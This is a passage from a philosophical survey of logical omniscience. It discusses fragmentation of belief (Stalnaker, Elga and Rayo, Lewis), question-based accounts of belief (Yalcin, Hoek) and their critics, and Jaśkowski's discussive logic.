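Stalnaker saw that this was not enough. In a passage that Bjerring and Tang quote, he imagines knowing of each axiom sentence in a logical system that it expresses a truth, and knowing that the system's rules always lead from true sentences to true sentences. Both pieces of knowledge are contingent, but together they entail, for each theorem sentence, that it expresses a truth. If his knowledge is closed under entailment, he must know this about every theorem sentence, but he writes that "of course I know no such thing."

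Fragments are supposed to explain how a person can fail to see a logical consequence of what they believe. One fragment might contain the information that it is raining, and another the information that AC Milan's game will be cancelled if it rains. As long as the two stay separate, neither contains the conclusion that the game is off. In the same way, the axioms and rules of a logical system might be scattered over several fragments, so that no single fragment entails a given theorem.

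The strategy needs both ideas. Schwarz points out in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)* that a necessary truth already belongs to every fragment, so merging fragments could never teach anyone such a truth. Merging can, however, add contingent information about sentences.

The view is most attractive in cases of explanation. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Schwarz explained this to his ten-year-old daughter by writing a two-digit number with digits a and b as 10a + b, which equals 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number and its digit sum leave the same remainder when divided by 3. For example, 57 is 45 + 12. He reports that at no point could she have said she hadn't known what he was telling her. She already knew each fact he used, and the explanation put them together.

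### Attaching logical information to what the agent has in mind

Elga and Rayo turn Stalnaker's strategy into a decision theory by using access tables with a coherent credence function in each row. They call a sentence salient in a situation if the agent is attending to it there. Their central idea is that a person who understands "and", "or" and "not" needs logical information in each row only about how those words work on the sentences salient in that row.

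This is possible because a row's credences range over possible worlds, including some where the symbol "&" doesn't work as it does in ours. A credence function can therefore be coherent about worlds while giving some probability to ones where the sentence "S&W" is true and "S" is false. For salient sentences, the information in the row has to exclude such worlds. If "S" and "(W&R)" are salient, the agent must respect the entailment from "S&(W&R)" to "(W&R)", but need not respect the one from "(W&R)" to "R", because "R" is not salient. The paper compares this to attending to a forest without attending to each of its trees.

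They prove that the requirement is equivalent to local coherence. For any sentences A and B that are salient in condition c,

- P_c(¬A) = 1 − P_c(A);
- P_c(A∨B) = P_c(A) + P_c(B) − P_c(A&B);
- P_c(A&B) is no greater than P_c(A) or P_c(B).

If these laws had to hold in every row for all sentences, and credences also had to respect every entailment, the agent would be logically omniscient. Under the local version, one row can respect the step from A₁ to A₂ and another the step from A₂ to A₃. No single credence function has to satisfy both inequalities, so the chaining proof fails. An agent is logically competent if every obvious entailment appears somewhere in the table.

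The paper's example of competence without omniscience is Gottlob Frege. He invented his logical system and understood it as well as anyone could, but did not see that it contained a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him about it in 1902. On this account, each obvious inference was available to Frege in some row, but the information that one of his axioms had a blatantly inconsistent instance was available only in rows where that instance was salient, as it became when he read Russell's letter.

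### Watson and the five-pound bet

On this theory, an agent thinks by making new sentences salient. Each time the agent attends to some sentences, the logical information about them spreads to every row of the table. The agent conditionalizes every row on this information, setting the credence in worlds that conflict with it to 0 and scaling up the rest.

Elga and Rayo illustrate this with another of Moriarty's schemes. For £5, Watson can buy a bet that pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

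((S&¬W)∨S)&(¬(W&S)&((S&W)∨W))

The sentence is a contradiction. Its first half, (S&¬W)∨S, is true exactly when S is, because both disjuncts require S. Likewise, (S&W)∨W is true exactly when W is. So the whole sentence requires that it is sunny, that it is windy, and that it is not both.

Watson doesn't see this at first. Suppose his credence in the sentence is 0.2 when he considers it only as a whole. The bet then has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 5 = £15, and it would look worth buying at any credence above 0.05. Instead of buying at once, he thinks it over. Of the steps below, the paper works through the first two, and the others follow the same pattern.

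| Step | Sentences Watson attends to | What every row now includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S; ¬W | S&¬W is true exactly when S and ¬W both are |
| 2 | S&¬W; S | (S&¬W)∨S is true exactly when S is |
| 3 | W; S | W&S and S&W are true exactly when W and S both are |
| 4 | W&S | ¬(W&S) is true exactly when W and S are not both true |
| 5 | S&W; W | (S&W)∨W is true exactly when W is |
| 6 | ¬(W&S); (S&W)∨W | The second half of the sentence is true exactly when W is true and S is not |
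| 7 | The two halves | The whole sentence would need S to be both true and not true |

After step 7, every row gives the sentence probability 0, so the bet has an expected value of −£5 and Watson declines it. Each step is an act that he can evaluate by its expected utility, so the theory can also count stopping to think as rational.

An appendix gives a small model proving that Watson's starting point is consistent with local coherence. It treats the truth of each sentence as if it were settled by an independent toss of a fair coin, except where the salient sentences constrain one another. When Watson has only the whole sentence in mind, his credence in it is 1/2, so the bet looks worth £45. If he thinks in the order of the table, his credence stays at 1/2 for six steps, then drops to 0 at step 7, the first step that connects the whole sentence to its halves. The model shows that competence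 and ignorance can coexist, but it doesn't describe well how doubt builds up, since a real person would probably grow suspicious sooner.

Egan thinks the theory still asks too much, because everyone he knows would fail to respect some obvious entailments. He would prefer to measure competence by degrees. He also sees no reason to require logical information to reach every row, since Watson can decline the bet if it reaches only the row he is using. The requirement also has the awkward implication that a student who has checked each line of a hundred-line proof, one after another, should see at once that the last line follows from the first, whatever else is on her mind, because all hundred pieces of information are now in every row. Elga and Rayo call the proposal a toy model. It leaves out forgetting, and they accept that a more general version would probably exempt some rows.

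Sinan Dogramaci showed them that even a single row can be too demanding. A poker player is waiting for a card from a shuffled deck, and the salient sentences are "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart". Her credences are 4/52 for an ace, 13/52 for a heart and 1/52 for the ace of hearts. Local coherence requires her credence in "an ace or a heart" to be 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52. But a player whose credence is 17/52 because she counted the ace of hearts twice hardly seems irrational.

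Elga and Rayo concede the point and reply that a realistic account would fit "obvious" to the person's abilities, and that for human beings this standard would be too messy to state in a formula. The reply preserves the idea, since a weaker standard of obviousness could still vary from row to row. But ordinary people are then no longer required to satisfy the exact laws of local coherence, and nothing equally exact replaces those laws.

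### General rules inside one fragment

Bjerring and Tang raise a more serious objection. They grant both of Stalnaker's ideas but argue that omniscience returns within each fragment. Suppose a conclusion C follows from some premises by certain rules of inference. Their result, which they call local omniscience, is that an agent who knows in one fragment both the rules and that each premise is true also knows in that fragment that C is true.

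To know a rule, in their sense, is to know a general fact about sentences. To know modus ponens, for example, is to know that whenever a sentence "A" and the sentence "if A, then B" both express truths, so does "B". The proof starts from the fact that the premises are true and the rules hold in every world compatible with the fragment. The first sentence in the derivation that is not a premise follows from premises by one of the rules, so it is true in all those worlds too. The same reasoning applies to each later sentence, including C. Two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" are enough to derive sentences far too complicated for anyone to recognise as consequences.

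Defenders could say that no fragment ever contains both the premises and the rules. Bjerring and Tang call this extreme fragmentation and think it would leave ordinary competence unexplained. Someone who knows that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot there are many fountains there, can normally work out that there are many fountains in Rome. If the rule may always be missing from the fragment with the premises, we can't predict even that. Schwarz had made a similar objection in 2004. He thought a theorist should posit fragments only when a person's behaviour in different situations has no simpler interpretation, as with a split-brain patient who points to an object while sincerely denying any idea of where it is. If every calculation merged two fragments, nearly every mathematical belief would need its own fragment, and he saw no reason to posit so many except to rescue the theory.

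A subtler reply distinguishes knowing a rule in general from knowing its instances. People sometimes know a general pattern but fail to recognise a complicated formula as a case of it. Bjerring and Tang point out that this usually happens because people haven't grasped the formula's structure, whereas the agent in their argument fully understands the premises. They are right that the distinction doesn't help within the possible-worlds model, because a rule that holds for all sentences in every world of a fragment holds there for each particular sentence.

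Bjerring and Tang argue against Elga and Rayo that if a row respects one obvious entailment because it contains a general rule, it must respect every entailment the rule generates. The natural defence is that the later conclusions are not salient. Bjerring and Tang respond with the example of S₁, S₂, their conjunction S₁&S₂, and the slightly longer S₂&(S₁&S₂). If someone has all the parts in mind, along with the rule for "&", it is hard to see why one more "&" should make the longer sentence inaccessible.

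This argument does not refute the formal theory. The coin-toss model satisfies all the theory's requirements without omniscience, because its rows contain facts about particular sentences and no general rules. In the example, a person with S₂ and S₁&S₂ in mind must treat S₂&(S₁&S₂) correctly. But until she attends to that sentence, she need not treat correctly a longer one built from it. The information in a row extends only one step beyond the sentences she attends to, which is a reasonable limit.

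The problem is that no row may ever contain a general rule, yet a first-year logic student knows several. Elga and Rayo may be able to explain this. They hold that believing something about logic is a pattern across the whole table and consists largely of dispositions to say and infer things, so the student could know modus ponens in that sense without any row containing the rule for all sentences. Bjerring and Tang would call this ad hoc. It also gives up the natural thought that she solves her exercises by using the general rule she has learned. Bjerring and Tang's objection therefore succeeds against Stalnaker's own version, unless he accepts extreme fragmentation, and it commits Elga and Rayo to an unattractive view of what it is to know a rule.

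### Chess players and angle trisectors

Unfamiliar sentences can't explain mistakes in chess. A weak player knows the rules and can see the board, which together entail that one move is better than another, and he picks the worse one. If all such failures come from separated premises, the fragment he used to decide must have lacked either the rules or the position. Schwarz objects that the player took both into account. A reader replied that a strong player sees thirty moves ahead and a weak one three, so the rules and position alone never determine how well someone plays. Schwarz answered that the rules and position do entail the better move, and that the fragmentation strategy is committed to explaining how people miss such entailments by appealing to separate fragments.

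In *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, Soysal makes the same objection about chess and mathematics. She accepts Stalnaker's idea about sentences but replaces his fragments with a model of computation.

A defender could try to extend Elga and Rayo's treatment of attention to chess. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* notes that Stalnaker's strategy can cover representations other than sentences, so perhaps the player lacks the information that the board he pictures is one he can lose in two moves. But he has the whole board and all the rules in mind. He blunders because he hasn't worked out the lines of play, not because he lacks a premise, so the chess objection stands.

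Hartry Field's objection concerns false mathematical beliefs. One untrained person believes that a 60-degree angle can be trisected with straightedge and compass. Another believes that a certain map needs more than four colours. No possible world makes either belief true, so the possible-worlds model assigns them the same empty content. Yet the two people act differently, since one works with a compass and the other with coloured pencils. Field doubted that either attitudes to sentences or separate compartments could explain the difference.

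Elga and Rayo's view of belief gives a partial answer. They discuss Frege's false belief that every concept has an extension, roughly a set of the things it applies to. They say that to have this belief he needed only the dispositions typical of someone who has it, which in his case were mostly dispositions to assert and infer things. He did not need a row that assigned high probability to an impossible world. But a disposition to draw arcs with a compass is not linguistic. To explain it, a defender would have to find something possible that the trisector expects, such as that a protractor will show three angles of 20 degrees when she has finished. This is possible because a near miss can look exact, so a belief of that kind could guide her compass. It would not explain why she keeps trying when she knows her construction is only approximate and wants an exact one. Field's objection defeats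 an account that relies only on beliefs about sentences, and a broader account would still have to explain why she keeps trying.

### Limited access and limited processing

The chess player lacks the time or skill to use information he has. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* builds a general alternative on this point, starting from a machine that Stalnaker himself described. The machine receives two whole numbers. Component A registers whether one is odd or even, and component B does the same for the other. Given 1571 and 1591, both odd, the machine has information that settles whether their sum is even, but no part of it combines the two results, so nothing it does can depend on the answer. Adding a component C solves the problem by comparing the results and giving one output when they match and a different output when they don't.

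Once C controls the output, the machine can no longer act on whether the number given to A is even, because two odd numbers produce the same output as two even ones. That information stays inside A and never guides behaviour. A fragment has to guide behaviour in some situation, so the machine has limited access to information without having any fragments.

The article then describes a hypothetical machine that takes two formulas and applies an inference rule to the first, step by step, for a fixed time. If it reaches the second formula, it outputs that the first entails the second. If not, it stops. Suppose it has time for ten steps, and needs six to get from s₁ to s₂ and another six to get from s₂ to s₃. It will detect that s₁ entails s₂ and that s₂ entails s₃, but not that s₁ entails s₃, which would take twelve. A competent person behaves the same way, and the machine fails even though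 no premise is missing or stored elsewhere. Explanations of this kind also account for Schwarz's observation that people can combine two or three facts but not seven or eight, which is puzzling if the only question is whether the facts share a fragment.

The article turns the same point against Lewis. By closure, his street fragment included the belief that the railway did not run north–south. He should therefore have been disposed to say so in some situation, but perhaps he never was, because he had not worked it out. This is a fair challenge to the assumption that fragments are closed under all of classical logic, but, as the article admits, its force depends on facts about Lewis that nobody recorded. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's version avoids this challenge because a fragment need not contain all the consequences of its contents.

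Stalnaker accepted part of this. He wrote in 1991 that people fall short of omniscience because of computational limits, and in 2021 that dividing information up is only one way it can be unavailable. His machine also has information that settles whether each number is prime, but it would need further components to find out. The article aims to go further and explain every case of limited access by processing alone. That is harder to assess, because the machines' behavior is simply stipulated. For human beings, someone would have to measure how much effort each kind of inference takes. Otherwise, a theorist could blame any failure on a shortage of time. The article cites a model by Solaki and colleagues that assigns different amounts of effort to different rules and would need this kind of evidence.

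The two approaches don't always compete, either. An access table can describe the logic machine well enough. When someone gives the machine s₁ and s₂, the information that one entails the other is available, and when someone gives it s₁ and s₃, no relevant information is available. The table can't explain this difference or predict what would happen if the machine had twice as long. The processing account can, because twenty steps are more than twelve. It explains less about cases like the witness who confidently describes two different faces. More time would help her notice the conflict, but a shortage of time doesn't explain why she gives a different answer in each situation, each detailed and consistent.

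## Belief as answers to questions, the main rival account

Jack can say which flat Beatrice Ogden lives in, but he can't say who lives in flat 23-H. An access table handles this by listing two situations with different information in each. Several philosophers instead argue that "Where does Beatrice Ogden live?" and "Who lives in 23-H?" are different questions, and Jack has an answer to only one of them. On this view, belief is a relation between a person, a question and an answer. The best-developed version of the theory covers many of the cases that motivate fragmentation without dividing the mind.

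### Questions as ways of dividing up the possibilities

These philosophers treat a question as a partition, a division of all the possible worlds into non-overlapping groups called cells. Two worlds belong to the same cell if the question has the same complete answer in both. "What month is it?" has twelve cells. "It is July" picks out one of them, so it is a complete answer. "It is not July" picks out the other eleven, so it is a partial answer. "It is Tuesday" is not an answer, because every cell contains some worlds where it is true and some where it is false.

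The possible-worlds model counts "Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H" as one belief, because the sentence is true in the same worlds whether it answers a question about her or one about the flat. If beliefs are answers to questions, there are two beliefs here, and Jack has only one of them.

Seth Yalcin and Alejandro Pérez Carballo use partitions to explain how people can learn by thinking, without new information. Hoek's *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* retells Pérez Carballo's example of the Königsberg puzzle, which asks whether a round trip could cross each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. In this telling, Leonhard Euler solved it by first asking what pattern of links the bridges form between the pieces of land. Someone without the concept of such a pattern could describe every possible layout of the city, but would find it much harder to group the layouts by pattern.

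### War and nuclear war

Stalnaker gives the example of King William III of England, who believed that he could avoid war with France but had no belief about nuclear war, since he had no idea what one was. To simplify, suppose William believes that there will be no war, in answer to the question "war or no war?"

There is also no nuclear war in any world William leaves open, so on a unified model he believes there will be none. On Yalcin's version he lacks this belief, because "There will be no nuclear war" is not an answer to his question. The "war" cell contains both worlds with nuclear war and worlds with other kinds of war. Yalcin calls the statements that do answer a question visible. Relative to a question, a person believes every visible consequence of their view, but does not believe the other consequences until they ask a finer question.

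Mandelkern (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Mind & Language* that Yalcin's framework is extremely flexible about William's view on the question "nuclear war or no nuclear war?" William's state on that question may be undefined. If we think it is false that William believes there will be no nuclear war, we can instead give him a state that leaves both possibilities open.

The same freedom extends to the larger question "nuclear war, some other war, or no war?" Someone could tell all three possibilities apart, be sure in answer to William's question that there will be no war, and still leave nuclear war open in answer to the larger one. Someone could also believe that it is 20 April in answer to "What date is it?" without believing that it is April in answer to "What month is it?" Yalcin, himself a fragmentation theorist, places no constraints on how a person's answers to different questions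 fit together. Hoek thinks such constraints make beliefs useful for predicting what people do.

### Hoek's web of questions

*Questions in Action* (Hoek 2022) starts from choices, such as a guest deciding which wine to bring to a dinner. Hoek uses a table from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey that gives the value of each wine with each dish.

| | Chicken | Beef | Herring |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | −1 | 1 |
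| Red | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Rosé | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

Each column is a complete answer to the question "What is for dinner?" A choice raises a question if every complete answer to the question fixes the value of every option. If a person believes an answer to a question, then in any choice that raises the question, they will avoid an option if some other option is better in every case where that answer is true. A guest who believes that dinner will be chicken or herring brings white, because white is better than both other wines in both of those columns.

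One question is part of another if every complete answer to the larger question also answers the smaller one. For example, "What month is it?" is part of "What is the date?" Any choice that depends on the month therefore also raises the question of the date. Suppose a woman believes that it is 20 April and has to choose between two options, one of which is better on every day in April. That option is better if her belief about the date is true, so she chooses it, as someone who believed that it was April would. Hoek adds what he calls the Duck Principle: if people have the dispositions that go with a belief, and have them because of what they believe, then they have that belief. By this principle, she believes that it is April.

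This gives him closure under parts, meaning that anyone who believes an answer to a question also believes whatever it entails about the question's parts. A companion rule requires people with a view on a larger question to include in it whatever they believe about its parts. For example, Abby believes that Rio and São Paulo are Brazil's two biggest cities but has no view on which is bigger. Asked for the biggest, she must therefore think that it is one of those two. If she also left Salvador open, she would be allowing for something she had ruled out, and if she settled on São Paulo, she would no longer be undecided. Finally, nobody may believe a contradiction in answer to any question.

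William can still have no opinion about nuclear war, because his question and the nuclear question have no part in common. But "war or no war?" is part of the three-way question, so if he asks the three-way question, he must rule out both kinds of war, and he then believes that there will be no nuclear war.

The same rules allow a person to believe two premises and miss the conclusion. In Hoek's example, Cob believes that Hob is five foot five and that Nob is five foot six. These beliefs answer two questions, neither of which is part of the other, so Cob need not believe that Nob is taller. If he asks "How tall are Hob and Nob?", a question that contains both, his answer must include both heights, and "Nob is taller than Hob" follows as an answer to the same question.

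People's views form a web because many questions overlap. Views on the capitals of Europe and on the capitals of Asia must agree about Turkey and Russia, and a change in one view can spread along a chain of overlapping questions to a distant one. Hoek concludes that the web cannot be cut into fragments in a principled way. If someone had a view on every question, the rules would make their beliefs globally consistent and closed under entailment, so the unified model is the limiting case. But errors can spread along the same links, so a web contains them less well than truly separate fragments would.

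The rules exclude only blatant contradictions, where two beliefs conflict on a single question. Nobody can believe that Jill and Jack are over twenty-one and that Jane and Jill are under eighteen, since these beliefs give opposite answers to whether Jill is an adult. But Hoek's character Joe can believe that he is free on Wednesday, that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party, and that her party is on Wednesday, because these answer three questions with no common part. Hoek compares such beliefs to a Penrose triangle, a drawing in which each small region makes sense but the whole is impossible.

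### The same cases on both accounts

To illustrate missed deductions, Hoek describes Mandy, a criminology student who guesses that Michigan had about 150 murders last year. Asked about Detroit, which is in Michigan, she says at once that the city alone had over 200. He bases the example on an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick in which one group of Arizona students gave a median estimate of 200 murders for Detroit and another gave 100 for Michigan. Since the groups were separate, the experiment doesn't show that any one student held both figures.

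| Case | Fragments or access tables | Hoek's web |
|---|---|---|
| Jack can go from name to flat but not back | Two situations with different information | Two questions, one with an answer |
| Mandy guesses too low for Michigan | The Detroit figure is unavailable when someone asks about Michigan | She has a view on Detroit and no firm view on Michigan |
| Lewis points north differently on the street and on the train | Two maps, one for each place | One answer about the street, one about the railway |
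| Someone on Nassau Street asks Lewis which way the railway runs | East–west, if the street map is active and closed under logic | North–south, as everywhere else |

Lewis's three beliefs are like Joe's. Which way the street runs, which way the railway runs and whether the two are parallel are questions with no common part, so Hoek's rules allow all three answers. The rules even predict the pointing that Egan imagined, because the way to point for north depends on how the railway runs when one is on the train, and on how the street runs when one is on Nassau Street.

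The accounts differ in the last row. On Lewis's version of fragmentation, the place and the task determine which map he uses, and the street map implies that the railway runs east–west. On Hoek's theory, only the question matters, so if Lewis asked himself how both the street and the railway run, all three of his beliefs would bear on that question and he would have to give one up. If his beliefs were fragmented, he could answer one way on the street and another way on the train. Nobody recorded what Lewis would have said, but an experimenter could test the two accounts by asking the same person one question in two settings.

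We can turn any web of Hoek's into an access table by writing a row for each question and filling in the person's answer. Yalcin's version is already close to such a table. But an access table can't be turned back into a web if it gives two answers to one question. This makes Elga and Rayo's witness, who describes a bearded man at the line-up and a beardless one to the sketch artist, a hard case for Hoek. He could say that she is answering different questions, who did it at the line-up and what the face was like with the artist. But if a police officer asked her in both settings whether the man had a beard, Hoek's theory would allow only one answer, while an access table allows two. Hoek accepts that people with split brains or dissociative personalities may have two answers to one question, and regards such cases as pathological.

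The case of D.F., a patient who could post a card through a slot but could not turn one to match it, poses a similar difficulty. Both tasks depend on the angle of the slot, so they raise the same question. Hoek could reasonably deny that belief guides D.F.'s hand, but this is harder to say about people who can use information in only one format.

Hoek objects that access tables specify the conditions for using a belief separately from its content. If beliefs were available only under such conditions, "Mary thinks that beans keep her healthy" would not explain why she eats them every day. The objection is too harsh on Elga and Rayo, who group situations into broad, stable types. Still, Egan worried that a theorist could fit a table to whatever someone does, and Hoek's theory leaves less room for this because the choice itself determines which belief applies.

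### Omniscience returns

Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal (*Idle Questions*, 2024) argue that Hoek's theory brings back the problem it was meant to solve. Chip knows by heart that the security code on his bank card is 107. Every complete answer to "What is the code?" is a number, and every number settles whether the code is prime. So "Is the code prime?" is part of Chip's question, and by closure under parts the theory implies that he believes the code is prime. It also implies that he believes the code is the 28th prime, along with every other mathematical fact about it.

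The objection applies to one of Hoek's own examples. He denies that Joe, who believes there are thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs in a box, must believe that there are 156 eggs. But if Joe's belief answers "How many cartons are there, and how many eggs are in each?", the question of how many eggs there are in total is part of that question, and the theory implies that Joe believes there are 156.

The rule for combining parts into wholes also causes trouble. In Hoek's leading example, Juliet recognises that a smudged number ending in 6300 is Romeo's, but later she dials 212-529 and can't go on. As Kipper and colleagues point out, dialling those digits suggests that she has a partial view on "What is Romeo's number?" Whether the number ends in 6300 is part of that question, and she believes that it does. By Hoek's rule, she must then combine the two and know the whole number. The same problem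 arises for Lucille, who couldn't name the youngest von Trapp child but recognised "Gretl". If she had any view about the name, even that it wasn't "Heidi", the rule would imply that she knew the name.

A third difficulty comes from the use of possible worlds. "The code is a three-digit prime" and "the code is 101 or 103 or 107 or …", with every three-digit prime listed, are true in the same worlds and answer the same question, so the theory can't distinguish believing one from believing the other.

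Kipper and colleagues consider three ways out. The first is to say that Chip lacks only a belief about the sentence "The code is prime". But if he is deciding whether to switch to a prime code for security, his choice depends on the number, not on any sentence. The second is to add impossible worlds, but in some of these it would be 5 July without being July, so the month would no longer be part of the date, and the notion of a part would collapse. The third is to drop the two rules. Hoek derived them from his link between belief and action, so dropping them means giving up that link. The proof of the second rule does assume, questionably, that people who pick an option on its own would still pick it when a bet comes with it. Hoek could perhaps answer the Juliet case by giving up that rule, but he also needs it to bring Cob's two premises together.

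Hoek's 2019 chapter contains the beginnings of a reply. He says that a person gets the parts of a belief without further effort only if they already have the whole, and that beliefs with many parts are hard to acquire. On this view, Chip doesn't yet believe, as an answer to "What is the code?", that the code is 107. Kipper and colleagues anticipate this move and answer that almost any belief would then be extremely hard to have. They are right. Chip gives the bank teller the correct code without hesitation, and a theory of belief-guided action should allow that he believes it.

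### Circumstances beyond the question

Kipper and colleagues also find the link between belief and action too rigid. Juliet might be able to recite the number when asked but not dial it, or recall it when calm but not in a panic, even though the question is the same each time. They suggest that beliefs, like other dispositions, show only in normal conditions. Juliet acts on her belief if nothing unusual interferes, just as a match lights when struck if there is oxygen.

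The conference paper *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, by Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, turns this into a definition. Each statement has a set of normal circumstances. Someone believes the statement if they have a decision procedure that, in all of those circumstances and within the time available, never picks an option that another option dominates if the statement is true. The normal circumstances for "the code is 107" might include being asked for the code, and those for "the code is prime" might include being asked whether it is prime. Chip's procedure can handle the first question but not the second.

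Procedures also explain why beliefs tend to come in groups. Most people check that 294 is divisible by 6 partly by checking that it is even, so people who believe it is divisible by 6 usually also believe it is even. Someone who had memorised a list of multiples of 6 might not.

The definition is much like an access table, but Kipper and colleagues list the differences. Elga and Rayo use conditions to divide a mind into fragments, and each row of their table is closed under entailment. Kipper and colleagues attach circumstances to single beliefs, so a person need not have fragments and no set of beliefs has to be closed. This leaves a new gap, because someone has to specify which circumstances are normal for each belief, and Hoek could repeat his complaint that such a theory predicts little. Kipper and colleagues reply that we use a vase's fragility in explanations without listing every relevant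 condition. That is fair, but physicists can say independently why a vase breaks. Kipper and colleagues call their proposal tentative.

### Whether questions save computation

Murillo Vargas (2025), in *Why is Cognition Question-Sensitive?*, argues that questions reduce the computation that thinking requires. The amount required depends on how much information goes in and how fast the demand grows as more is added. Twenty independent yes-or-no matters yield 1,048,576 possibilities, but the question "Is it raining?" groups them into two cells. A question can also limit the kinds of information that matter, since "Where is London?" concerns places and not people. Questions would be especially useful for belief and planning, where anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant and a fixed barrier between topics would do harm. Perception doesn't seem to respond to questions, since asking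 one doesn't make a visual illusion go away.

Murillo Vargas no longer believes most of the paper's claims and calls this answer unworkable, without explaining why in the summary. The chess objection suggests one reason. Yalcin measures the size of a question in bits, the number of yes-or-no distinctions needed to tell its possible answers apart. Kipper and colleagues calculate that "What is the position?" takes about 133 bits and "Is there a forced checkmate?" takes 1. Yet players get the position right and miss the checkmate. A small question has a short answer, but finding it can still take a long search. The problem is worse for Hoek, who holds that belief is closed under parts. The position settles whether there is a forced checkmate, so on Hoek's account anyone who believed that the pieces stood in a certain position would already believe the answer.

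A thinker also has to find the right question, and Hoek uses an experiment by Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich to show how hard that can be. Jack, who is unmarried, is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George, who is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married one? Most participants (86%) said there was no way to tell. But the answer is yes, because Kate is either married or not. If she is married, Jack is looking at a married person, and if she is unmarried, she is looking at George. The hint that Kate is either married or unmarried contains no information, yet it makes the problem easy. This is the best evidence for the question account, since neither a missing premise nor a shortage of time explains why such a hint helps so much.

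### One set of credences, two answers

Recent work has taken up the more radical idea that the question changes what a person should believe. Jovićević (2025), in *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief*, gives the example of a marble drawn at random from an urn with 45 blue marbles, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow. Asked what colour it is, a sensible person says "I think it's blue." Asked whether it is blue or not, the same person says "I think it's not blue," because 55 of the 100 marbles aren't. In Jovićević's model, belief is a best guess, and a person believes the most specific answer that is sufficiently more probable than its equally specific rivals.

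Mandelkern makes the same point with a lottery in which Susie holds 450 of 1,000 tickets. If Billie holds the other 550, the natural answer to "Who will win?" is Billie. If 550 people hold one each, the natural answer is Susie, although her chance of winning is the same.

Hoek's rules forbid this pattern, since "Is it blue?" is part of "What colour is it?" and the two answers conflict. But the two theories may describe different attitudes. Hoek's believers rule possibilities out, while Jovićević's only guess, and Jovićević leaves open how such guesses relate to full belief. The urn case also differs from the crossword solver's, where the credence itself shifts with the question. The person guessing about the marble has one coherent set of credences throughout, which a unified model represents well, but sincerely gives contradictory answers a moment apart.

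## Logics that keep inconsistent information in separate parts

The person guessing about the marble gives contradictory answers to two questions, but is unlikely to say "I think it's blue and not blue." Several logics allow for this by letting a person believe A and believe B without believing "A and B", which is enough on its own to prevent explosion.

Logicians use the term adjunction for the step from two separate premises, A and B, to the single sentence "A and B". Reasoning from several premises amounts to joining them with "and" and then reasoning from the resulting sentence. Someone who never joins beliefs from different fragments therefore can't reach any conclusion that needs premises from more than one fragment.

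For example, Lewis held three beliefs about Princeton: (a) the street runs roughly east–west, (b) the railway runs roughly north–south, and (c) the two are roughly parallel. Given the geometry, any two of these entail that the third is false. Lewis's street fragment contained a and c, and his railway fragment contained b and c. By Lewis's rule, something is true according to a person's beliefs if and only if it is true according to some one fragment. So a, b and c are each true according to his beliefs, as are "a and c" and "b and c", but "a and b" and "a and b and c" are not.

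The street fragment also contains "not b", so both b and "not b" are true according to his beliefs. The argument that Princeton is in Ohio uses two premises, "b or Princeton is in Ohio" and "not b". The railway fragment contains the first, because it contains b, but only the street fragment contains the second. No fragment contains both, so no fragment contains the conclusion, even though every fragment obeys all of classical logic.

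### The price of keeping "and"

Other logicians stop explosion without giving up adjunction. Graham Priest's logic of paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) describes, allows a sentence to be true, false or both. Suppose a is both, b and c are simply true, and "Princeton is in Ohio" is simply false. Then "a and b and c" is both true and false, and so is its negation, but "Princeton is in Ohio" does not follow from them because it is only false.

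This account of Lewis has two drawbacks. It implies that he believed the impossible conjunction, which he denied. It also implies that he could not infer from a and b that the street and the railway are not parallel, because the logic gives up some ordinary inferences even from premises a person has in mind together. Fragmentation preserves those inferences whenever one fragment contains the premises.

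Lewis also considered counting something as true according to a person's beliefs only if every fragment contains it, which would always give consistent results. The person would believe c, and that exactly one of a and b is true, but would believe neither a nor b, despite having asserted both. Lewis thought this a legitimate notion, but it fails his requirement that whatever is explicitly affirmed in a body of information is true according to it. He doubted that any useful notion could meet that requirement, limit the effects of contradictions and still treat "and" and "or" in the usual way.

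### A discussion between consistent people

Lewis explained his rule informally and referred readers to earlier work for the technical details. Some of that work was by Stanisław Jaśkowski, who built the first formal paraconsistent logic (a logic without explosion). Jaśkowski had noticed that physicists sometimes use conflicting hypotheses to explain different groups of phenomena. He presented his logic in 1948, in a paper available in English as *A propositional calculus for inconsistent deductive systems* (1999).

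Jaśkowski's model is a discussion in which each participant is consistent but may disagree with the others. De Martin Polo's *Discussive Logic* quotes Jaśkowski's instruction to read each statement as if it began "in accordance with the opinion of one of the participants in the discussion". Jaśkowski formalizes this by putting ◇, "it is possible that", in front of every statement and using the modal logic S5, in which ◇A is true if A is true in at least one possible world. Each world represents one participant's opinions. In this "discussive" logic, B follows from a set of statements if ◇B follows in S5 from the same statements with ◇ in front of each.

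Suppose three people discuss a street and a railway in Princeton. One thinks the street runs east–west and the railway northeast–southwest. Another thinks the railway runs north–south and the street northeast–southwest. The third thinks both run northeast–southwest. Then "the street runs east–west", "the railway runs north–south" and "the two are parallel" all hold in the discussion, but nobody accepts more than one of them, so no conjunction of two follows from the three statements. *On Paracomplete Versions of Jaśkowski's Discussive Logic* (Mruczek-Nasieniewska, Petrukhin and Shangin, 2024) explains that P and Q may have come from different participants, so it doesn't follow that anyone put forward "P and Q".

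This result is weaker than Lewis's because he starts from a known division into fragments, while the discussion starts only from the three statements. With ordinary connectives, a conclusion follows in discussive logic only if it follows from a single statement. If one person says that the last train leaves at eleven and another says that it is now midnight, we can't conclude that the last train has gone.

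Jaśkowski wanted his logic to be rich enough for practical inference, so he added a special conditional, "if anyone says p, then q", which he defined as ◇p → q. Suppose one person says it is midnight and another says "if anyone says it is midnight, then the last train has gone." It follows that the last train has gone, although the premises came from different people. The logic allows information to pass between participants in this way only where someone has asserted such a conditional.

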